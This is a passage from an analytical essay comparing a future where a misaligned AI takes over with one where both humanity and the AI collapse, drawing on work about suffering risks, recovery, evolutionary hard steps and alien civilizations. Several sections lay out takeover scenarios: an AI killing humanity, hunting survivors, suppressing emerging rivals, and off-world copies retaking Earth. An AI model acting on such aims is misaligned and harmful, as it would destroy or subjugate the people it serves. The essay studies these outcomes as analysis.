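Suppose joint collapse is worth 0, leaving aside the surviving animals and anyone who might come later. Suppose also that the AI's future has a 99% chance of being mildly good, with a value of 1, because its workers happen to be content. In the other 1% of cases, a near miss fills many galaxies with miserable creatures, with a value of −200. The expected value of AI succession is then 0.99 − 2 = −1.01, which is worse than joint collapse even though AI succession has a 99% chance of turning out better.

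But a calculation that includes a very bad future should also include a very good one. Suppose instead that the mild future has a 98% chance, a very good future worth 200 has a 1% chance, and the very bad future has a 1% chance.

| How we weigh the outcomes | Value of AI succession |
| --- | --- |
| Happiness and suffering count equally | 0.98 |
| The terrible future counts double | −1.02 |
| Equal weights, with extra caution about bad outcomes | −2.98 |

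The last row uses a rule that gives more weight to the worst cases than expected value does. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* argues that we should weight them this way, and that doing so can sometimes favour an earlier extinction. Expected value can be calculated by starting with the worst outcome, −200, then adding 201 for the improvement to the mild future, multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well (0.99), and 199 for the further improvement to the wonderful future, multiplied by the chance of that (0.01). The total is 0.98. One simple cautious rule squares the two chances first, which gives −200 + 0.9801 × 201 + 0.0001 × 199, or about −2.98.

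These numbers are invented, but they show that the most likely future can matter very little. Halving the value of the mild future would lower the first result by 0.49, while raising the chance of the terrible future from 1% to 2%, with the extra percentage point taken from the mild one, would lower it by 2.01.

### Indifference and cruelty

An AI that doesn't care about minds may not create many of them. Its robots might work well without feelings, and a paperclip maker would use most of its resources for paperclips. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a future run by beings with very alien values would often be close to neutral. But if that future spanned galaxies, even one close to neutral could contain more misery than there has ever been on Earth.

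Deliberate cruelty also seems an unlikely aim. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that a paperclip-making AI dislikes happy people no more than we dislike paperclips. Very few of the aims an AI could have involve making others suffer.

This argument would be more convincing if AIs got their aims at random. Barnett hopes that learning from human writing will give them some human kindness, but human writing also contains plenty of revenge. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies how spite, sadism and punitiveness can emerge in language models and how to steer them away from these traits. An AI could easily end up with a mild taste for punishing its enemies, and even a mild taste would matter if the AI controlled a galaxy.

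### Gloor's fail-safe AI

Gloor thinks it may be much easier to avoid the worst futures than to reach a good one. A good future requires the right people to build the first superintelligence, work out which values to give it, find a way to build those values into it, and guard against many errors that are hard to foresee. He proposes that some researchers instead work on making the AI cause less suffering if control fails.

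One of his ideas is a backup goal, simpler and less ambitious than the AI's main goal, that would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. It is hard to choose tests that people with different values can accept and that work when they should. He also suggests dummy goals for early experiments, which would be easy to program and interesting enough to measure progress, but fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly became very powerful. Other researchers could look for the kinds of AI that would fail most horribly and concentrate on controlling them, so long as this work didn't speed up the development of those AIs.

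In the example where the terrible future counts double, suppose these measures cut its chance from 1% to 0.1% and raise the chance of the mild future by the same 0.9 percentage points. The value of AI succession then rises from −1.02 to about 2.59. Everyone would still be dead, but there would be much less reason to prefer joint collapse.

The measures would be hardest to introduce at careless companies, which need them most but would have little interest in them. Researchers who worry about near misses would probably welcome the measures as a safety net.

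### The dispute over human survival

Brauner and Grosse-Holz wrote mainly about whether it is good for humanity to survive and spread through space. They compare the aims of future agents with the aims we would have after long and careful thought. The two sets of aims might agree, be unrelated, or be directly opposed. They think opposition is by far the least likely, because there are so many other things to want. If some future agents deliberately create happy minds and hardly any deliberately create miserable ones, the future should be good on balance. Accidental suffering would matter less, since a mind designed for happiness could feel far more of it than a mind designed for work feels of either happiness or suffering.

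DiGiovanni denies that this makes survival good in expectation. On a strongly suffering-focused view, no number of happy minds can make up for miserable ones. He also doubts that we can rely on later generations to correct our mistakes. The values that spread furthest will probably be those that favour spreading, and people who hold them may add to suffering while believing they are doing good.

Part of the disagreement is about the ratio of effort that reduces suffering to effort that creates it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate this ratio for someone who cares only about reducing suffering, using numbers they call wild guesses. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would care about, in which case a quarter of all altruistic effort would go into relieving their suffering. They also assume that future agents put 40 times as much effort into good aims as into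 directly opposed ones. On these assumptions, about 5% of the effort reduces suffering and 2.5% creates it, so survival does more good than harm.

DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses for the sake of argument but thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most. At that ratio, 4.5% of the effort reduces suffering and 10% creates it, which reverses the conclusion. The two amounts are equal at 21 to 1. Nobody can measure the ratio for civilizations that don't yet exist, so we can't use this calculation to decide which estimate is right.

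The case for optimism about people also gives little support to AI succession. It depends on future agents wanting some of what we would want, and a misaligned AI may want none of it. In that case, only the happiness the AI creates by accident would offset the suffering it creates by accident.

### Whether emptiness would also be better than humanity

If an empty universe is better than one run by an AI, it might also be better than one run by people. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give made-up values for spreading through space, where 0 means that nobody does so. They use these values to illustrate a different point, but the values also show what would stop the argument from extending to people.

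| | Indifferent agents in control | Good agents in control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suffering-focused view | −100 | −10 |
| View that also values happiness | −5 | 100 |

A misaligned AI is most like the indifferent agents, who produce a future worse than an empty one on both views. Human survival could lead to either good or indifferent agents, since people might later lose control to another AI. On the view that also values happiness, human survival is better than emptiness if the chance of good agents is above about 5%. On the suffering-focused view, no chance is high enough. For someone who gives each view a 50% chance of being right, the chance of good agents must be above 54%.

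With these numbers, an argument against the AI becomes an argument against humanity too, unless happiness can make up for suffering and people are likely enough to put real effort into creating good lives. Someone who denies that happiness can make up for suffering might still favour humanity's survival if humans would relieve more suffering elsewhere than they caused. DiGiovanni doubts that they would, and even suspects, very tentatively, that a misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than people would. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* gives a related warning that an AI which faithfully followed society's present values could make their flaws permanent.

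Brauner and Grosse-Holz discuss the argument that it is safer to let humanity survive and leave the decision about space to wiser descendants. They think it is weak, because descendants wise enough to call off a bad expansion would probably have managed it fairly well anyway. In their table, the argument changes only one value, from −10 to 0, which lowers the 54% threshold to about 51%. It doesn't change the futures with indifferent agents, who wouldn't call off a bad expansion.

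People can also reject this step without predicting the far future. Those who think humanity is valuable for its own sake have a reason to want it to continue that doesn't apply to the AI. Others may think that what we owe to people alive now matters more than any amount of value in later centuries.

Even someone who concludes that an empty universe would be best has strong reasons not to try to bring it about. DiGiovanni argues against any attempt to raise the risk of extinction, because it would betray people with other values and discredit the effort to reduce suffering, and it might cause a catastrophe that left survivors in a worse world. The person attempting it could also be wrong about ethics. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* recommends trying to improve the future people will have if they survive. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral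 Value of the Long Term*, argues that preventing extinction could be worthwhile even if the future would be worse than extinction, because the same precautions prevent smaller catastrophes that could leave civilization on a worse path.

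## Survivors, recovery and new intelligent life on Earth

An AI that has stopped running no longer uses the land or keeps anyone else from using it, so any human survivors could rebuild. If no one survived, another species might eventually evolve the intelligence to build cities.

Neither human recovery nor new intelligent life is likely while the AI persists. The AI might cover the Earth's surface with factories, and if it wanted to keep its power, it would have reason to stop rivals while they were weak. A new intelligent species would probably need millions of years to appear, giving the AI plenty of time to notice. The AI might choose to protect the planet or give power back to people, but nobody could make it do so. Anyone who wants a civilization on Earth, and doesn't much mind whose, therefore has some reason to prefer that the AI fail too. The strength of that reason depends on how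 likely human survivors or the descendants of other animals are to build one.

### How few people could start again

Humanity could survive enormous losses. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, puts the minimum viable population at 100 to 1,000 people. This is the smallest number with enough genetic variety to repopulate the Earth, assuming a reasonable balance of the sexes. A smaller group might also survive. The ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers have grown rapidly.

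Rodriguez considers three catastrophes and judges how likely each is to cause extinction within about a generation.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

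Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate.

Much of Rodriguez's optimism comes from how scattered the survivors would be. Suppose eight million people are left in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all 800 die out is 0.99 to the power of 800, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45%, but she doubts that groups that large would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

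This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she warns that it understates the risk if they aren't. An AI catastrophe might well violate this assumption, because an engineered virus that lived on in animals could reach every group, and so could an AI that spent its last months hunting for survivors. If such a threat has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are.

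Critics complain that people quote Rodriguez's low estimates as though they covered every way a collapse could end in extinction. But she sets aside indirect routes, such as a second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation that leave people too weak to survive the next disaster. One reader found it unclear whether her conclusions account for survivors fighting each other with leftover weapons of mass destruction. She calls the work a first step, and few others have gone further. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department for the subject.

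### What survivors would have to rebuild with

Most survivors wouldn't have to grow food immediately. In the mildest of her three cases, Rodriguez expects leftover supplies to keep some people alive for one to ten years, which would give them time to learn to farm. Learning to live off the land can be hard. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition, stranded in the Arctic, slowly died because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people today are probably subsistence farmers, and many of them already know how to feed a family without industry.

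Survivors who could farm would still be a long way from recovery. They would have to relearn how to smelt metal, make glass and generate electricity. Rodriguez doesn't estimate the chance that technology would stagnate for good, so we can't use her figures to work out how likely survivors are to rebuild an industrial society. The science writer Lewis Dartnell, one of the experts in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), discusses how survivors could rediscover essential information. A lot of it is in libraries, but books rot, and a surviving chemist might be a thousand miles from the book she needs.

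How much is left depends on the kind of catastrophe. A virus leaves tools, dams and libraries intact. A nuclear war destroys many of them and may bring years of cold. Rodriguez expects people to live through those years on stored food, fish and crops that tolerate the conditions. An AI that kept operating for several decades could leave even less, if it stripped cities for metal and covered the best farmland with solar panels.

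Survivors might also have to industrialise with charcoal, water power and salvage, because we have already burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Metal would be less of a problem unless the AI had taken it, since the ruins would hold more copper and steel than most mines.

### Survivors who never recover

Suppose the survivors farm and raise children but never rebuild the old world. By Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, because the term covers both the early extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. If all that matters is whether the human species dies out, the same outcome is a success.

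The philosopher Toby Ord likewise groups extinction with an unrecoverable collapse that would deprive us of our future. He wants much more effort to prevent both, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

Some rough arithmetic shows why they put human survival in the same category as extinction. If ten million people survive, and the population stays at that size for a million years with an average lifespan of 50 years, 200 billion people will live after the catastrophe. That is probably more than have ever lived. But it is only 0.04% of the 500 trillion future people in Sagan's calculation, and a far smaller share of the number who might live if humanity spread through space.

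People who value something other than how many people live may see much less of a loss. The survivors would still have friendship, singing and jokes, and they could remember the dead, though they would probably never finish our science. Someone who values the human species for its own sake would be glad of every century it survived. On the equivalence view, it is good that the survivors escape an early death, but the existence of later generations is no reason to prefer this outcome to one in which everyone died.

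The loss can also be measured as an expected loss, since nobody could be sure at the time that the survivors would never recover. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano says that he draws no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses and tends to think about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. If survivors had a 40% chance of a full recovery and would otherwise achieve almost nothing more, the expected loss would be about 60% of that potential.

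A humanity that lives permanently under an AI has also lost most of its potential in Bostrom's sense, unless the AI uses the future in a way that people would have wanted. His definition therefore puts ten million free farmers in the same class as eight billion well-fed subjects. Someone who cares mainly about welfare may prefer the subjects' lives, while someone who cares about self-rule, or wants to keep even a small chance of recovery, may prefer the farmers'.

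### Whether they would build dangerous AI again

If survivors fully recovered, they would again be able to build the technology that nearly destroyed them. They would have the same motives to build it, including profit and fear of their rivals. They would also know from the ruins that thinking machines were possible, which the first inventors had to discover.

A rebuilt society might be more careful if it remembered what the AI did. One that recovered in 200 years could still have written accounts, while one that took 5,000 years might have only legends. But the survivors might never have known the cause. A farmer whose neighbours all died of a strange fever, just before the power went off, would have no way to tell that an AI had released the virus.

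Suppose survivors have a 50% chance of recovering, and a recovered civilization has a 60% chance of handling AI safely. The chance of a good second attempt is then 30%. If half of the recovered civilizations that mishandle AI also end with the AI dead and survivors facing the same odds, all later attempts together raise the total chance of success only to about 33%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the survivors' first recovery matters much more than any later one.

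### The hard-steps model

If no people survive, another species would have to become intelligent. The best-known reason to doubt that this would happen comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. Intelligent life took about four billion years to appear on Earth, and the brightening Sun may make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about one billion more. Carter was puzzled that the time intelligence took to evolve is so similar to the total time Earth stays habitable, since evolution has no obvious connection to the ageing of stars.

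Carter argued in 1983 that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. He thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, so most planets never produce it. On the rare planet where it does evolve in time, it will probably still have taken a long time.

Carter's explanation was that intelligence depends on one or more hard steps. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he calls a step hard if it is unlikely to happen in the time available. By analogy, a burglar who has an hour to open several locks in turn, each of which usually takes a day, will nearly always fail. If he does succeed, he is likely to open the last lock near the end of the hour.

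The more hard steps there are, the less time is left, on average, after the last one. The chance of having completed *n* hard steps by time *t* grows in proportion to *t* to the power *n*, so on average about 1/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period remains after the last step. If the Earth is habitable for 5.2 billion years, four hard steps would leave about one billion years.

Newer climate models suggest that more time may be left. As the Sun brightens, rock weathering removes carbon dioxide from the air, and researchers used to expect land plants to die from a lack of it in about a billion years. *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) finds that the decline in carbon dioxide may slow and temporarily reverse, which would let plants survive for 1.6 to 1.86 billion years, until the heat kills them. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026), using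 a three-dimensional climate model, also finds a limit of about 1.8 billion years. With that much time left, the formula gives two or three hard steps instead of four.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, tested Carter's argument against the dates of four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They began by assuming almost nothing about how long each transition usually takes, giving equal probability to every order of magnitude from a few minutes to ten billion billion years. They then used the dates to update these probabilities, correcting for the fact that nobody would be here to study them unless every transition had happened in time.

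In Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' versions with three or four transitions, more than 99% of the probability fell on rates that give intelligent life less than a 1% chance of appearing while the Earth is habitable. This result depends strongly on the starting assumption, because the dates can't rule out extremely long waits. Once the expected wait is much longer than the Earth's lifetime, the dates fit a wait of a trillion years about as well as one a billion times longer. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that intelligent life would look likely only if the upper limit on the waits were set unreasonably low. Evidence that one of the transitions had happened twice would change their estimates a great deal.

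### Starting with animals

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ask how often a lifeless planet produces intelligence. After the collapse of both humanity and the AI, evolution would have a large head start, because surviving animals such as lizards and crows already have complex cells, sex and brains. If the hard steps toward intelligence were the origin of life and of complex cells, evolution would not have to repeat them. But if the hard step was language, a second intelligent species might be extremely unlikely.

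The average time the surviving animals would take to produce an intelligent species is therefore the key number. If the chance of their doing so is the same in every million years, it is simple to calculate how likely they are to succeed before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

| Average wait | Chance in 1 billion years | Chance in 1.8 billion years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 million years | 86% | 97% |
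| 1 billion years | 63% | 83% |
| 10 billion years | 10% | 16% |
| 100 billion years | 1% | 2% |

If intelligence is very unlikely to evolve, the longer climate estimate of how long plants will survive nearly doubles the chance that it evolves again on Earth, but the estimate adds much less if intelligence evolves easily. That chance depends more on how hard the last step to intelligence was than on when plants will die out, and both are disputed.

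The wait would also depend on which animals survived. A virus that killed only people would spare chimpanzees, whose ancestors split from ours only several million years ago. If a disaster killed every large animal, much more evolution would be needed, though the extinctions might also open niches for the survivors, as the end of the dinosaurs did for mammals. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* argues that the danger of such disasters can make rare transitions happen sooner.

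### A history without hard steps

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that any of the steps were hard. The main evidence that a step was hard is that it seems to have happened only once, but they offer other explanations for this. The descendants of an earlier success may have died out and left no recognisable fossils. Or the first species to succeed may have taken all the available space, or changed the environment so much that no other species could repeat the step.

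Humans may be preventing other animals from evolving humanlike intelligence. Crows use tools, octopuses solve problems, and Mills and colleagues find no single trait behind our technology that other animals clearly lack. Humanlike intelligence might have evolved several times among our relatives, and our ancestors may have driven the others, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If so, our disappearance would give other animals a chance to evolve it, though an AI that persisted might prevent them from doing so.

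Mills and colleagues also offer an explanation for Carter's coincidence. People need at least about half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. An open fire needs almost 90% of today's level. On this account, intelligence evolved late because there was too little oxygen earlier, and once there was enough, it could evolve without great luck. The next intelligent species wouldn't have to wait billions of years for oxygen, because it is already in the air.

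They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. One test they suggest is to look at the atmospheres of distant planets. If they are right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on older Earth-like planets.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their calculation in which intelligence was impossible until there was enough oxygen and vertebrates lived on land. Faster rates became more plausible, but over 60% of the probability still fell on rates that make intelligence less likely than one in a trillion. This shows again how much their starting assumption matters, and that the last step could be improbable even if the oxygen explanation is right. We know of only one species that has built industry in those 400 million years. We would see at least one however unlikely it was, so we can infer little from our own existence about how soon there might be another.

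### Messages for a later civilization

In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Christiano imagines a disaster that kills every animal larger than a lizard. He guesses that the lizards' descendants would more likely than not travel to space eventually. If only plants survived, he would be less confident that there was enough time for this. He would prefer people to be the ones who travel to space, but would be "pretty happy" for the lizards to take our place if we were gone.

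He therefore suggests leaving them a message, which could include explanations of selected technologies, advice on keeping the peace and warnings about the dangers of AI.

The hardest part of leaving a message would be getting anyone to find it, because erosion and the movement of the Earth's crust would bury or destroy almost any monument over hundreds of millions of years. Kulveit proposed using a large magnetic anomaly in Russia, which a young civilization would probably discover early and which is unlikely to move much. There could also be thousands of sites, each with a map of the others, so that the civilization would need to find only one.

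They would then have to understand it. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, was sceptical that they could, partly because of a warning that experts had written for a nuclear waste site. It says that nothing valued is buried there, which he thought would make any curious civilization start digging. Christiano replied that a sign is much harder to make understandable than an archive. An archive could explain 10,000 concepts with a hundred pictures and a hundred sentences each, and the lizards' scholars would have good reason to spend years studying it.

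According to the summary of Christiano (2018) in *Sending a message to the future*, the project would cost about $10 million and make extinctions not caused by AI about 1/300 less bad. By the time of the interview, he thought $100 million was more realistic, which makes the project about a tenth as cost-effective if the benefit is the same. He also thought work on AI risk was probably a better use of money.

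His estimate leaves out AI because he was thinking of an AI that takes our place, after which there would probably be no lizard civilization. If the AI also collapsed, such a civilization could still arise, and its readers would need his warning about AI more than most. The warning would have to be written carefully, since readers would also learn from it that such machines can be built. People would have to bury the archive before the catastrophe because they would have little chance to do so afterwards. Human survivors might find it much sooner than the lizards and would understand its pictures far more easily.

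### An AI that fails late

An AI might rule the Earth for thousands of years and then fail. In one online discussion, a participant suggested that it could run out of a resource that it needed but people didn't, such as helium. Its data centres would shut down while the planet could still support people who farmed by hand. Another participant objected that if an AI could no longer power itself from sunlight or nuclear fusion, the Earth would probably be uninhabitable too. The first agreed that the idea was improbable, because an industry large enough to use up the helium would probably have ruined the planet by then.

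If people were still alive under the AI, its failure would free them, but they might be less prepared than survivors of an early collapse. They might have gone a hundred generations without farming or repairing a pump. The leftover food that Rodriguez counts on would exist only if the AI had been storing it for them.

If no people survived, the prospects for new intelligent life would depend on how much other life the AI had left. Suppose its industry had killed everything except microbes, and some of the surviving microbes had complex cells like ours. It took about 1.8 billion years to get from the first such cells to people, which is as long as Earth will stay habitable under the most generous climate estimates. Survivors the size of a lizard would save most of that time.

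An AI that failed late on Earth might also survive elsewhere, since by then it could have copies around other stars. If the copies' goals included retaking Earth, they could return long before surviving animals, such as lizards, evolved the ability to use tools.

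## What other civilizations would do with the unused resources

An AI that takes over the nearby galaxies keeps everyone else out of them. If it fails in its first winter instead, a civilization from elsewhere may one day use them. One of Neyman's readers ranked AI succession slightly below joint collapse for this reason. The argument can count against an AI takeover even if the resulting future would be mildly good, because another civilization might have used the same resources better.

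### How much an AI would displace

Only the resources that both the AI and another civilization would reach matter here. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so some galaxies are too far away for anything leaving Earth today to ever reach. If the nearest civilization is so distant that its territory would never overlap with the AI's, the AI takes nothing from it.

Let *a* be the average value of what the AI would do with a galaxy, and *v* the average value of what other civilizations would do with it. Let *f* be the share of the AI's galaxies that other civilizations would have used if the AI had failed. Leaving aside what happens on Earth, AI succession is better than joint collapse when *a* is greater than *f* × *v*.

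Suppose *a* is 0.1 and *v* is 0.5. AI succession is then better than joint collapse by 0.1 per galaxy if nobody else would come, and worse by 0.4 if others would have used every galaxy. The two outcomes are equal when *f* is one fifth, so if others would do much better than the AI, they need to reach only a small part of its territory for joint collapse to be better. If *v* is negative because the others would fill their galaxies with misery, displacing them counts in the AI's favour.

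Nobody knows *f*, and the two best-known attempts to work out who else is out there point to very different values.

### Civilizations that expand

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) models "grabby" civilizations, which spread in every direction at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and stop only where they meet another grabby civilization. They also prevent new civilizations like ours from appearing in their territory.

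Hanson and colleagues use grabby civilizations to explain why humans appeared so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. In the hard-steps model, if intelligence requires six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long is 64 times as likely to produce it. Most civilizations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars, which makes our appearance after only 13.8 billion years surprising. It is no longer surprising if grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, because new civilizations can only arise in empty space before the grabby ones reach it.

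The model has three parameters, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe.

| Parameter | What fixes it |
| --- | --- |
| How often grabby civilizations appear | Humanity's date, treated as typical of the dates when they start |
| How fast they expand | The absence of any visible alien territory in the sky |
| How steeply their numbers rise with time | The number of hard steps, judged from the history of life on Earth |

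The first estimate requires only that humans could become grabby, whether or not we ever do, and that our place and time are typical of those where grabby civilizations begin.

The second estimate depends on a selection effect. Suppose a civilization starts a billion light-years away and expands at half the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light reaches us after one billion years and its frontier after two, so we could see it coming for a billion years. If it expanded at 90% of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years between first seeing it and losing our chance to develop. Since we see nothing, Hanson and colleagues conclude that any grabby civilizations expand very fast.

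They estimate the third, the number of hard steps, from two time spans. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left on Earth, which suggests about four hard steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or thirteen. Their model uses six as a cautious middle value, and they consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants also expand, they could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. If nobody from Earth expands, the other civilizations would arrive later because they would have to cover the whole distance themselves.

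In this model, *f* is close to 1. If an AI from Earth fails, neighbouring civilizations will take nearly everything it could have taken. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because the expansion of the universe may carry some galaxies out of their reach before they arrive. Neighbours who came soon enough might also prevent any new intelligent species from evolving on Earth.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that we are early. It is much weaker if there were fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than about 50 billion years. The newer climate models give Earth's plants 1.8 billion more years, and that remaining time suggests two or three steps, which is at the edge of that range. Planets of small stars may also be poor places for life, since many always keep the same side facing their star and are exposed to its flares. Hanson and colleagues reply that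 these problems rule out only life that develops as it did on Earth. Ocean worlds, for example, would avoid most of them.

The speed estimate would also change if aliens were hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread through space without leaving much trace, so an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that nobody is expanding. Hanson and colleagues consider a similar case, in which alien territory looks only slightly different from the rest of the sky. Civilizations could then be expanding more slowly, and astronomers might detect the borders of their territories as long circular arcs. Quiet neighbours could still displace an AI or be displaced by it, but if they are machines, the freed galaxies might go to another AI rather than to living creatures.

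### The case that we are alone

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the apparent absence of other civilizations should not surprise us. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that other civilizations should be common, yet we have found none. People usually conclude that they should be common by multiplying best guesses, such as the fraction of planets where life begins and the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent.

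Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how single estimates of uncertain factors can mislead. Suppose nine factors multiply together to give the chance of intelligent life around a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect about a hundred civilizations, and an empty galaxy would be practically impossible. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make life extremely rare. Using only the middle values leaves out this possibility.

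The real uncertainty is far wider than in the example. Nobody knows how easily life begins, and Sandberg and colleagues represent this ignorance with a distribution whose standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude. Their mean number of detectable civilizations in a galaxy like ours is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. Before taking into account that we have seen no other civilizations, they give a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Using other researchers' published guesses instead gave 30% and 10%.

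They then updated on the fact that we have seen no one, which can mean several things.

| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilization within about 60 light-years | 57% | 42% |
| No galaxy whose starlight a civilization has largely captured | 66% | 54% |
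| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row has by far the largest effect, and it assumes that we would notice if someone had settled nearby. If machines could settle there undetected, the right figure lies between those in the first and last rows, depending on how likely we are to have missed them. The results also depend heavily on the enormous range assumed for how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues found that assuming life begins far more easily on a typical planet did not change the result much, but a discovery that life had begun independently on Mars would presumably change it a great deal.

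In Hanson and colleagues' model, each grabby civilization ends up with at least 100,000 galaxies, so the nearest one probably started far outside our galaxy. Both papers are therefore compatible with the Milky Way having no other advanced civilization. They disagree about whether there are any within a few billion light-years, and radio searches of nearby stars provide very little evidence about that.

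If we are alone in the observable universe and no other civilization appears later, *f* is zero and the AI displaces nobody. We would then compare its future with one in which the galaxies stay empty. Even if other civilizations exist in the observable universe, they may be out of reach, because we can see light from places that nothing leaving here now could ever get to. Someone who gave each account a 50% chance, and took *f* to be 0.9 on Hanson's and 0 on the other, would use 0.45.

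### Soares's scale

In a 2022 essay, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, compares what different rulers would do with the part of the universe that a civilization from Earth could reach. The expansion of the universe and the defended borders of any advanced aliens limit this region. Soares sorts futures into seven levels and uses an empty region as the line between acceptable and dystopian ones.

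| Level | What the future is like | Compared with an empty region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | Better |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilizations | Better |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with typical fairly happy people of 2022 | Better |
| Conscious meh | Much conscious experience, but less good than that | No worse |
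| Unconscious meh | Little or no conscious experience | No worse |
| Weak dystopia | Bad, but far from the worst possible | Worse |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Worse |

Soares expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone and fill its territory with something pointless, such as tiny molecular shapes, an outcome he calls "unconscious meh". He puts the chance of strong dystopia at close to zero whoever is in charge, because hardly anyone would try to make everything as bad as possible.

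He expects more from aliens. His best guess is that a randomly chosen alien species, with an AI that did what the species wanted, would produce a future much better than an empty one. He also guesses that about a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He has no real argument for this figure, only a sense that building AI safely is hard but possible, and that some species will be wiser or better coordinated than we are.

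If people somehow never build superintelligence, he thinks there is a 50% chance that aliens would eventually overpower us, a 30% chance that a misaligned AI built by aliens would, and a 20% chance that we would keep control.

| Level | People keep control | All three possibilities combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong utopia | 14% | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 68% | 15% |
| Pretty good | 3% | 21% |
| Conscious meh | 7% | 15% |
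| Unconscious meh | 7% | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1% | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | About 0 | About 0 |

We can work backwards from these odds by assuming that alien-built AIs would always produce unconscious meh, which is roughly what Soares expects of misaligned AI. Aliens who kept control of their own AI would then have about a 45% chance of a future that is pretty good or better, a little under 30% of conscious meh, just over 20% of unconscious meh and about 5% of weak dystopia. These results are approximate because of rounding, and Soares calls his probabilities very rough, unstable and off-the-cuff.

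He concludes that people should not destroy themselves and hope that aliens make good use of the stars. He thinks that a human future guided by a safe superintelligence would be far better than one run by aliens, and that even people without superintelligence would probably do much better than aliens. But joint collapse and AI succession both rule out a good human future, so only his ranking of aliens above misaligned AI matters here. Someone who accepts that ranking should be relieved that the AI failed, provided that aliens would arrive.

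Soares expects that they would. He argues from our early appearance, much as Hanson and colleagues do, that intelligent life is probably fairly common. Since nobody has yet consumed the Earth, he thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light-years away, and he supposes that what happens in a sphere with a radius of about 250 million light-years depends on us. Using Hanson's figure for galaxy density, that sphere contains about 130,000 galaxies, close to the bottom of Hanson's range.

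In a footnote, Soares says that if the nearest aliens were 500 million years away and we died out, a sphere of stellar fuel 500 million light-years in radius would be entirely wasted. This seems too pessimistic if the aliens are still expanding. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a delay of 500 million years would use up only about 5% of its life and leave most of the fuel for the aliens.

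### Why evolution might produce better heirs

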